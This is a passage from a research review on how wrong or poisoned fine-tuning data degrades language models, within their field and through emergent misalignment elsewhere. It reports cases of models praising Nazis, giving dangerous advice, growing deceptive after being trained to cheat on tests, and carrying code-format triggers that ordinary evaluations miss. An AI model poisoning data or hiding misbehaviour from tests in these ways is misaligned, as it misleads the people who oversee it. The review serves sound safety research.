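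These complications make a legal forum harder to audit than a health forum. To review the Reddit posts that Henderson and colleagues collected, reviewers would need to know where each person lived, when they asked, and what the law there was at the time. The researchers kept posts with more than eight net upvotes, a filter that provides none of this information. Without it, reviewers would have to exclude some posts or guess the location, and that choice could change the result considerably. Experimenters who train models on wrong legal or financial advice avoid this problem because they write or select the wrong answers themselves.

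## How many wrong examples does it take to make a model worse at its own field?

A model fine-tuned on data with 10% to 25% wrong answers usually loses little accuracy in its field. Heavy losses begin somewhere between 30% and 75%, depending on what the model has to produce. Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions do harm at the lower end of that range, while worked mathematical solutions with wrong results can train a model almost as well as correct ones. Several of the experiments had no comparison model trained only on correct examples, so it is hard to separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the training itself.

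### GPT-4o at five levels of error

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested this question most directly in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They fine-tuned the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded by newer models, on questions and answers about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. They trained each model for one pass through its set. For finance, health and law, they made one series of sets with obvious errors and another with subtle ones. For code, they used only errors they considered obvious.

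The paper prints some answers from the models with the most errors. A model trained on obvious legal errors answered that home insurance doesn't cover fire. One trained on subtle errors answered that US patents still go to the first person to invent something, although priority now goes to the first to file. The code model built a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed. Few laypeople would spot that fault, so "obvious" seems to mean something different for code than for the other fields.

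To test the models, the researchers generated 100 questions per field with OpenAI's tools and had a language model rate each answer as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or dangerous. The table shows the percentage of answers rated poor or dangerous, calculated from the results in the paper:

| Field and type of error | Untouched GPT-4o | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 90% wrong |
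|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 29 | 49 |
| Finance, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 85 |
| Finance, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 67 |
| Health, obvious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 56 | 77 |
| Health, subtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 84 |
| Law, obvious | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 41 | 90 |
| Law, subtle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 85 |

The paper's summary column, which gives the percentage of acceptable answers, shows 0 instead of 100 in most of the rows with no bad answers.

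The counts are also uncertain. The rows for subtle errors in finance and health add up to only about 50 answers each, and a result of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Ouyang and colleagues write that they repeated every run three times, but they don't report how much the results varied. In the methods section, they write that three experts sorted the examples into correct and incorrect, but in the limitations section they refer to correctness labels provided by OpenAI.

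#### Do the results support the conclusions?

According to the abstract, 10% to 25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance", but according to the results section, the same amount has an insignificant effect. The counts of bad answers support the results section. With 10% incorrect data, no model gave more than 3% bad answers, and with 25%, none gave more than 5%, compared with 4% for unmodified GPT-4o on code. The discussion and conclusion repeat the abstract's claim and add that misaligned and dangerous answers rose tenfold, but these counts show no such rise. The claim would fit the data much better if it referred to sets with 10% to 25% *correct* examples, so the authors may have confused the correct and incorrect percentages.

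Their other main conclusion is that at least half the data must be correct. This is roughly right, but 50% is just one of the five levels they tested, and the true turning point could be somewhat above or below it. With subtle errors, the models gave no bad answers when 50% of the data was wrong and 6% to 22% bad answers when 75% was wrong, so performance broke down somewhere between those levels. With obvious errors, 8% to 10% of answers were already bad when half the data was wrong, which a company offering medical advice would probably consider far too many.

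The temperature setting may also have hidden some of the damage. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the researchers set it to 0, so the models always picked the most probable next token. Suppose training leaves a model with a 70% chance of starting a correct answer and a 30% chance of starting a wrong one. At temperature 0 it will start the correct answer every time, but at a higher setting it will go wrong in roughly 30% of cases. This could partly explain why models gave so few wrong answers even when half the answers they were trained on were wrong.

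Two of the three authors, Ouyang and Jin, worked for Invisible Technologies, whose website offers AI developers expert annotation, fine-tuning and "research-grade" data. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying that its software and experts help companies clean and label their data. The abstract's call for "extremely high-quality data curation" suits the company's business, so the paper's stronger claims are worth checking against the counts. But the paper also advises companies to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning, even though Invisible sells fine-tuning services.

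### Separating errors from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model worse even if every example is correct. To measure the harm from errors, an experimenter therefore needs a second model trained on the same number of correct examples. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train one. The point labeled "100% correct" in their graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

This matters most for the top rating. The table below gives the percentage of answers that the judge rated excellent:

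| Field and type of error | Untouched GPT-4o | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious | 24 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Finance, obvious | 92 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Finance, subtle | 92 | 12 | 24 | 27 |
| Health, obvious | 92 | 42 | 44 | 32 |
| Health, subtle | 92 | 46 | 48 | 40 |
| Law, obvious | 78 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Law, subtle | 78 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

In fields other than code, models trained on data with 10% wrong examples gave far fewer excellent answers than the original model. Raising the proportion of wrong examples to 50% made little difference, and with subtle finance errors, the share of excellent answers rose. This suggests that the errors didn't cause the initial drop, since five times as many should have made it clearly worse.

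A more likely cause is that the models learned the style of the training answers. The fine-tuned models' answers printed in the paper are only a few sentences long, and a judge might rate a short, correct answer as good and a fuller one as excellent. Training a model on 6,000 correct examples would test this explanation.

Other experiments confirm that correct data can do harm. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from 95.2 to 90.8 after fine-tuning on the reference solutions. When trained instead on data from a model that had not seen the answers, it scored 95.1. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models answered factual questions best after 240 training examples, and that more examples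 often lowered their scores. Ouyang and colleagues used 25 times as many examples, but with a different model and a different kind of test.

### Wrong labels and short answers

The heaviest losses at moderate wrong shares come from tests with short, fixed answers. In *RobustFT* (2024), Luo, Luo and colleagues trained three models on data with 30%, 50% or 70% wrong answers, as a baseline for a method of cleaning such data. These are the scores of the largest Llama model they used, Llama 3.1 8B:

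| Test | Untouched | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic subjects | 65.3 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
| ARC, academic subjects | 82.7 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 47.5 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research | 72.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| Drop, reading and arithmetic | 87.2 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 66.4 |
| FPB, finance | 75.5 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 34.9 |

On the biomedical test, the score fell by 5.6 points when 30% of the examples were wrong and by 35.3 points when 50% were. The score of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell similarly, from 66.4 to 61.7 and then to 39.8. These drops are much steeper than those Ouyang and colleagues found in health with the same percentages of wrong examples. This may be because a short answer is either right or wrong, whereas a judge of open-ended advice can call an imperfect answer acceptable.

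Luo and colleagues also compared their models only with untouched ones, not with models trained on clean data, so their results could understate the damage from wrong answers as well as overstate it. On the finance test, all three models improved after training on data with 30% wrong answers, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, rose from 39.9 to 56.2. It probably learned the task from the other 70%, and clean data would probably have raised its score further.

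*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) includes both comparisons. The experiment replaced 20%, 30% or 40% of the answers with wrong ones in three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and translating from English to French. These are the results for the passage questions, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the words match the correct answer:

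| Model | Untouched | All correct | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |

Compared with clean training, training with 20% wrong answers lowered scores by 1.8 to 7.1 points on this task, up to 3.7 on reviews and up to 1.3 on translation. But even with 40% wrong answers, the models were nearly always better than before fine-tuning. Of the 27 combinations of model, task and share of wrong answers, only one scored lower than the model had before fine-tuning (Qwen2 on reviews, at 40% wrong). A developer can therefore find that a faulty training set improved a model without noticing that a clean one would have improved it more.

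Llama-2 did much worse when 30% of the examples were wrong than when 40% were, which suggests that chance differences between runs can be 20 points or more. The models are also old and small. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and the largest of the three, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023. The errors were also crude, since a wrong answer to a passage question was simply the answer to some other question.

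### Medical advice can change while exam scores hold up

A general test of a field may miss serious damage to one part of it. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, studied data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful text in training data. They instructed a model to give harmful replies to real patients' notes, then fine-tuned other models on those replies. The poisoned replies discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations, or ordered unnecessary scans. For comparison, they trained the same models on clean replies.

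Poisoned training greatly changed the advice it targeted. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after clean training and 20.4% after poisoned training. Its rate of dangerous drug recommendations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. For Llama-3.3 70B, which is larger and newer than the models in Luo and colleagues' experiment, vaccine recommendations fell from 100% to 12.9%, and dangerous drug recommendations rose from 5.5% to 94.5%.

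For some of the older models, the full effect of the poisoned answers was visible only in comparison with clean training. Llama-2 70B recommended vaccination in 86.6% of cases after clean training but only 2.5% after poisoned training, a difference of about 84 points. Its rate before any training was only 8%, so a comparison with that starting point would have shown just a small drop.

GPT-4o's scores on three medical question sets changed much less. In seven of the nine comparisons (three kinds of poisoning on three tests), the scores after poisoned and clean training were within about three points of each other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoning didn't markedly harm general medical ability, but the other two results don't quite fit that conclusion. On MedMCQA, the model with poisoned vaccine advice scored 69.9, compared with 73.6 after clean training. On PubMedQA, the model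 with poisoned drug advice scored 61.2, compared with 67.7. Each gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though both gaps are small next to the changes in the targeted advice.

Those scores come from models trained only on poisoned examples. Harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect leveled off at a poisoned share of about 75%, but vaccine advice kept getting worse. The researchers conclude that an attacker would need to poison a substantial share of the examples. The newer Llama-3.3 was easier to poison than the Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more resistant than the older GPT-4.

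All the poisoned answers on a topic pushed the model in the same direction, unlike scattered mistakes, which may partly cancel out. The results are therefore a poor guide to what the same share of ordinary medical errors would do.

### Code that fails its tests

Automated tests can sort thousands of training examples into passing and failing, so experiments on code can be much larger. But failing solutions often come from harder problems, and a model may learn more from a failed attempt at a hard problem than from a correct answer to an easy one.

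Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, avoided this difficulty by using the same problems in both training sets. For each of about 41,000 problems, they took one solution that passed most of its tests (85% on average) and one that failed nearly all of them (5% passed). They trained Cohere's Command 7B separately on each set. The model trained on the passing solutions solved 3 percentage points more of the test problems on its first attempt.

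The gap is small for a comparison between mostly right and mostly wrong code, but the training data probably also included other material. Gureja and colleagues added 70,000 high-quality public code samples and a small amount of general text in all their experiments. If they did so here, the failing solutions made up only about 35% of the training set.

Some of the failing solutions may also have been correct. A language model wrote the tests, and experienced programmers who reviewed a sample of its simplest tests judged only 21% both correct and complete. Of the solutions that failed these tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. Mislabeled solutions would make the two training sets more alike, so the true effect of wrong code could be larger than 3 points.

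Training on solutions that passed at least 60% to 80% of their tests gave better results than requiring a perfect score. The researchers credit the more varied and unusual solutions that the stricter rule would have discarded. When the tests were weak, relaxing the rule made the model slightly worse.

#### When wrong solutions seem to help

The effect of difficulty is clearest in *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), where Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues at Nvidia trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on solutions written by the model DeepSeek-R1. They scored it on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems:

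| Training data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1 |
| Solutions that passed their tests | 151,251 | 47.0 |
| Solutions that failed their tests | 151,251 | 52.3 |

The model trained on failing code beat the one trained on passing code by 5.3 points. On a second test, CodeContests, the two were almost equal, at 15.5 and 15.3. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder problems, which probably explains the result. The model trained on the full set did best even though about 66% of the solutions in it hadn't passed their tests, but that set was also three times as large. The experiment shows that deleting errors can hurt a model more than keeping them if hard problems are deleted too, though it doesn't show that errors are harmless.

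Other attempts to clean code data had mixed results. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) reports that choosing examples by their test results was only marginally better for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B than choosing them at random, again because the filter removed useful questions. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), a code model solved 39% of HumanEval problems before fine-tuning, 51% after training on a full dataset, and 50% after training on the same dataset without its low-quality code. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. HumanEval checks whether code works, so these scores don't show whether the cleaned data made the model's code safer.

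*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found a clearer benefit. Removing solutions that failed their tests before the last stage of training improved the model's first attempts on all three evaluations, but made little difference to whether at least one of several attempts was correct. The result comes from one training run for each version, and the filtered set was smaller, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong solutions either.

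None of these experiments measures how the share of *insecure* code in the training data affects the security of the code a model writes. Observational evidence suggests that faults can carry over from training data to generated code. According to *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models are more likely to reproduce a bug if their training data contained only the faulty version of the code and not the fix. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, 2026), a review of 114 papers, identifies an unmet need for experiments that can attribute faults in generated code to specific faults in the training data.

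### Worked solutions with wrong results

Wrong answers do the least damage in mathematics, where the training examples include long written reasoning. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a small model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. They sorted the solutions by final answer into 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong ones, then trained separate copies of several models on each set. The models included four sizes of Qwen3 (2025) and the older Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

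On average, the models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones. They also kept 94.7% of the improvement over the untouched models. On science, coding and general reasoning tests, the difference averaged about one point.

Yu and colleagues argue that the models mainly learned how to work through a problem step by step. A single arithmetic slip can make the result of a long solution wrong even if most of its steps are correct. Nor did the models simply memorize the wrong results, since Qwen3-4B solved about 13% of the training problems before fine-tuning and 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to them, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. Short medical or legal advice has far fewer correct steps around an error, which may be why wrong answers did more harm in those fields.

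The researchers also added wrong solutions to a small set of correct ones. With 512 correct solutions alone, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.4% on five mathematics tests. When they added five wrong solutions for every correct one, making 83% of the set wrong, the score rose to 26.4%. The larger set had six times as many examples, though, so this does not show that wrong solutions are as useful as the same number of correct ones. Adding wrong solutions also helped less as the number of correct solutions grew.

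Earlier experiments found a similar result, but with a more visible drop in performance. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), Qwen2.5-14B scored 53.5 after training on correct solutions, 50.3 after training on wrong ones, and 50.0 after training on both. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on model-written solutions with wrong answers can even improve a model more than training on correct solutions written by people. This is probably because the model-written solutions are closer in style to what the model would write itself, and many of their steps are correct.

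These scores count only final answers, and a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after training on another model's reasoning. On 784 questions that it answered correctly both times, the share of wrong reasoning steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The experiment did not vary the share of wrong training examples, but it shows that training can make a model's reasoning less reliable without lowering its test score. Training on wrong mathematical solutions could have a similar effect, which these scores would miss.

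## How many wrong examples does it take to make a model misbehave outside its field?

In tests by OpenAI researchers, GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions when 25% of its training examples contained subtle health errors, or when 75% contained insecure code. Those tests used ordinary questions. A later team worded its questions to look like the training data and found that models misbehaved after training on sets with only 5% insecure code. The number of bad examples, the length of training and the choice of model also affect the result, so no single percentage separates safe training sets from harmful ones.

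### What counts as misbehavior

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards, some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to code praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not do this.

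Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment and extended it to bad advice. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank. The team asked each model 44 questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5 for how evil they were. An answer counted as misaligned if it got a 4 or 5, which required showing an intent to harm or control people, or promoting something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power wasn't enough. The team treated garbled, off-topic and absurd answers as incoherent and replaced them with new ones, so that a model that had broken down would not score as misaligned.

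Many other teams use the original method, which has eight questions. A judge model gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, and the answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked these eight questions because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight but 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. A model trained on a given dataset could therefore have a misalignment rate of zero on one test and well above zero on another.

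### Mixing right and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of several fields and to give every question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In one question, a user reports nosebleeds after visits to the sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna to get used to it. The subtly wrong answer attributes the nosebleeds to a spike in blood pressure and recommends a daily low-dose aspirin beforehand, which would make the bleeding worse.

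Training sets of entirely wrong answers caused misalignment in every field tested, and sets of correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which excludes absurd answers, because models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

The team then mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping each set at 6,000 examples. With subtle health errors, misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were wrong. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500), and even then the effect was mild. Wang and colleagues suggest that code had a weaker effect because their code examples came from a different process and because models trained on code sometimes reply with code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

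Wang and colleagues warn that 25% is not a lower bound, since other researchers have changed models' behavior with much less poisoned data. The wrong answers in these mixtures came from a language model, and the effect was different when the team trained models on human mistakes.

### Why narrow errors spread

To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which a person can interpret. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after training on wrong answers. One feature that became more active, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in models trained on wrong answers, the misalignment decreased.

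Their explanation is that a general model was trained on the words of many kinds of people, including villains and pranksters, and can imitate them. If the fine-tuning answers are all bad advice, a shift toward imitating a character who gives bad advice makes all of them more probable at once. But such a character also behaves badly in other ways, so the shift also affects answers about money, marriage and politics.

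The researchers tested one step of this argument directly. When they strengthened the toxic persona feature in the original model without training it further, the model's loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. They also trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by rewarding wrong answers. In their reasoning, these versions sometimes described themselves as playing a "bad boy" or similar character.

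When just 5% of the training examples were wrong, the feature became noticeably more active for both code and health, though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Wang and colleagues propose using the feature as an early warning, and another of their experiments supports this. A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored 0% on the main questions while the feature was more active than normal, and further tests found that the model had become more deceptive. But a more active feature is not itself harmful behavior, and 5% is not a threshold for misalignment on these questions.

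#### Disagreement about the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model does not switch to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training data. After fine-tuning, the questions most similar to the training data drew the most evil answers. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure uses the layer of each model that gave the best result, though the pattern appeared in many layers. The researchers found no such pattern when they instructed a model to act evil, and they conclude that the two phenomena are different.

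They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, for instance, made it less harmful. This may help explain why Wang's team needed a much higher share of wrong examples for code than for health advice. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports that misalignment appeared more readily when the test questions had the same underlying structure as the training prompts, and when the questions left more room for a harmful answer.

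Other evidence favors a mechanism of misalignment that different fields share. In an experiment described in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed parameters involved in misalignment from one field, then fine-tuned the model on bad examples from another. The removal often reduced the misalignment, whereas removing random parameters did not. But Li and colleagues found that, in one model, bad medical advice and insecure code caused almost unrelated internal changes, with a similarity of −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. The similarity between the changes from bad medical and bad financial advice was 0.77.

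The two views are partly compatible. A model could have learned a general tendency to behave badly and still show it mostly on questions that resemble the bad examples. If so, a test with ordinary questions would underestimate the damage.

### Rapid repair

Misalignment from insecure code is easy to reverse, at least on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

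On a broader set of 179 questions, some kinds of bad behavior had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Correct examples from another field therefore seem to stop the misbehavior from spreading, but not to fully remove the original fault.

### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

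Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, present the main challenge to the 25% and 75% thresholds. They mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in proportions from 0% to 100%, and trained GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the eight standard questions in two ways. In one version the model received only the question. In the other it also received an instruction to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, which is a piece of text inside a program. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

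| Model | Question alone, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Code-like format, 20% insecure code | Code-like format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

A developer who asked only the plain questions would have judged GPT-4o safe even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. When the prompts used the code-like format, more than a fifth of its answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the data, and raising that share to 90% made little further difference. Some answers were misaligned even at 5%. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to the same prompts, so the format alone did not cause the misalignment.

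The misaligned answers included the same harmful advice and extreme opinions as in the original experiment, and they weren't about code either. Other references to programming also triggered them, such as a note that the user was a professional Python programmer.

GPT-4o looked safe here at 90%, whereas Wang's team saw mild misalignment at 75%. The good examples probably explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the prompts did not indicate which kind of answer would follow. In the later experiment, all the code was insecure and all the conversation was harmless, so a model could fit the data well by behaving badly only when a prompt looked like programming. The teams also scored answers differently, which could account for some of the gap.

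Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, with both insecure code and bad computer security advice. For the security advice, the trigger was a request to explain things to a complete beginner. Many real users make such requests, but few developers would think to test them.

#### Poisonous recipes

In another experiment, the good and bad examples were both recipes. The researchers had a language model write fish and seafood recipes that each included something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. They mixed these with safe recipes, none of which contained fish, to make training sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

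When 20% of the training examples were wrong, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. But it gave some misaligned answers to versions of the questions that mentioned fish or the sea. The rate was 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

These rates are much lower than those for insecure code, but the training data was also much less closely related to the questions. The paper's main text reports no misalignment on the standard questions at any of the three levels, but its appendix reports some for GPT-4.1, even at 10%.

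#### Does a warning label help?

Training data can contain wrong material for good reasons, as when a computer security course needs examples of insecure code. Betley's team trained models on data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching or another legitimate purpose, and the models seemed aligned. But when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with questions framed as classroom material, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%.

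They also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 trivia questions with confident, false answers, under an instruction stating that the model gets trivia wrong and is truthful about everything else. When they repeated that instruction in the test, 21.6% of the answers to the eight questions were misaligned if another model had written the false trivia answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The original GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers under the same instruction. Explaining during training why an answer is wrong can limit the damage, but repeating the explanation later can also trigger misalignment.

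#### What remains after repair

The same researchers checked whether later training on good data removes conditional misalignment. They trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, which is consistent with Wang's results. In the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned.

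That is about ten times the rate for the standard questions, but only about ten answers out of 2,400. The repair was therefore far more effective than the mixing, though it did not remove all the misalignment. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also remained somewhat misaligned in the code-like format.

### The number of bad examples and their share

A few hundred bad examples can make a model misbehave outside its field if it is trained on nothing else. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice that Wang's team had published. About 45% of the model's answers to the test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples (295) had about the same effect, while training on a random 1% (59) had little effect.

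This 5% is easy to confuse with a wrong share of 5%, but every example in the smaller set was still bad, so its wrong share was 100%. Wang's mixtures at the 5% level contained almost the same number of bad examples, along with 5,700 good ones:

| Model and bad examples | Bad | Good | Wrong share | Misaligned on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, career advice (Paulo and colleagues) | 59 | 0 | 100% | Little |
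| OLMo 3 7B, career advice (Paulo and colleagues) | 295 | 0 | 100% | About as much as with all 5,900 |
| GPT-4o, subtle health errors (Wang and colleagues) | 300 | 5,700 | 5% | No |
| GPT-4o, subtle health errors (Wang and colleagues) | 1,500 | 4,500 | 25% | Yes |
| GPT-4o, insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | 4,500 | 1,500 | 75% | Mildly |

Around 300 bad examples misaligned one model on their own, while a similar number mixed with thousands of good ones had no visible effect on the other. The models and the type of advice also differ, so the table can't prove that the good examples explain the different results. But Wang's repair experiment, in which fewer than 200 good examples reversed the damage from 6,000 bad ones, makes that explanation plausible. A cleaner test would train one model on the same 300 bad examples and vary only the number of good ones.

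The failure of 59 examples to misalign OLMo may be due more to the training schedule than to the examples. The model processed 16 examples at a time, so training ended after about four steps, but the researchers had set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) to reach its full value only after ten. When they repeated a small set for as many steps as training on the full data took, the most harmful 1% of examples caused most of the usual misalignment, while the least harmful 1% still caused almost none.

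#### Some bad examples matter more than others

Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by how much each one had pushed the model toward misaligned answers, which they estimated from the adjustments it caused to the parameters. They then checked the ranking by removing examples and retraining the model, usually 12 times per condition. Removing a random 20% of the bad advice left the misalignment rate at about 45%. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

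In the last case, the model became more misaligned even though it had seen fewer bad examples, apparently because the weaker bad examples had diluted the stronger ones, as good examples do. Choosing only 5% of the data produced an even wider range, from about 20% misaligned answers with the least influential examples to 60% with the most influential.

The examples at the top and bottom of the ranking look quite different. One of the most influential tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but not outrageous. A language model tended to rate the more influential examples as more clearly wrong and more overconfident. But these qualities explained only part of the ranking, and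 the researchers don't know what explains the rest.

This seems to contradict Wang's finding that subtle errors do slightly more harm than obvious ones, but "subtle" may mean different things in the two cases. The aspirin advice was dangerous but hard to recognize as wrong, while the beginner's course is only unhelpful. An error that is both mild and hard to notice might do less harm than we would expect from either team's averages.

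A developer could not delete the same list of worst examples for every model, because in the career and education data, examples that ranked high for one model sometimes ranked low for another. Repeated runs of the same model gave similar rankings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

Paulo and colleagues also trained OLMo on a set of half good and half bad advice. Even a random fifth of that set made the model misaligned, so 50% wrong examples is more than enough for this model and this kind of advice. They did not test lower percentages.

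### Training length and model size

The same bad data can have no measurable effect early in training and a strong one later. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, saving copies of the open models during training. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences and compared it with one trained on secure code.

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), did so in both runs. Three others became misaligned in one run. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned.

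In the code experiments, the models had usually learned to write insecure code before they misbehaved elsewhere. At the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment, they had learned 93% of that skill on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 had processed about 1,000 insecure examples by then (eight steps of 128). With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This may be partly because the test includes questions about human safety, a subject close to that of the reckless advice.

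Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from training for too long and that developers can avoid it by stopping early. Their evidence for code is fairly good, but they counted a checkpoint as safe if their test found no statistically significant difference, so they could have missed small effects. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, which suggests that early stopping can hide misalignment, as mixing does.

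Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation between size and misalignment of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The code result depends mostly on models above 200 billion parameters. Bad advice can misalign small models too, and Paulo and colleagues did this to several with as few as 1 billion parameters.

### Newer models

Some recent models resist emergent misalignment much better than others, though it isn't clear that newer models in general do. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items in all. For each kind they calculated

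shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before),

so a behavior that rises from 20% of answers to 60% has a shift of 0.5. The table shows the averages across all datasets and behaviors, along with the change in the models' scores on three ability tests:

| Model | Average shift | Change in ability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
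| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
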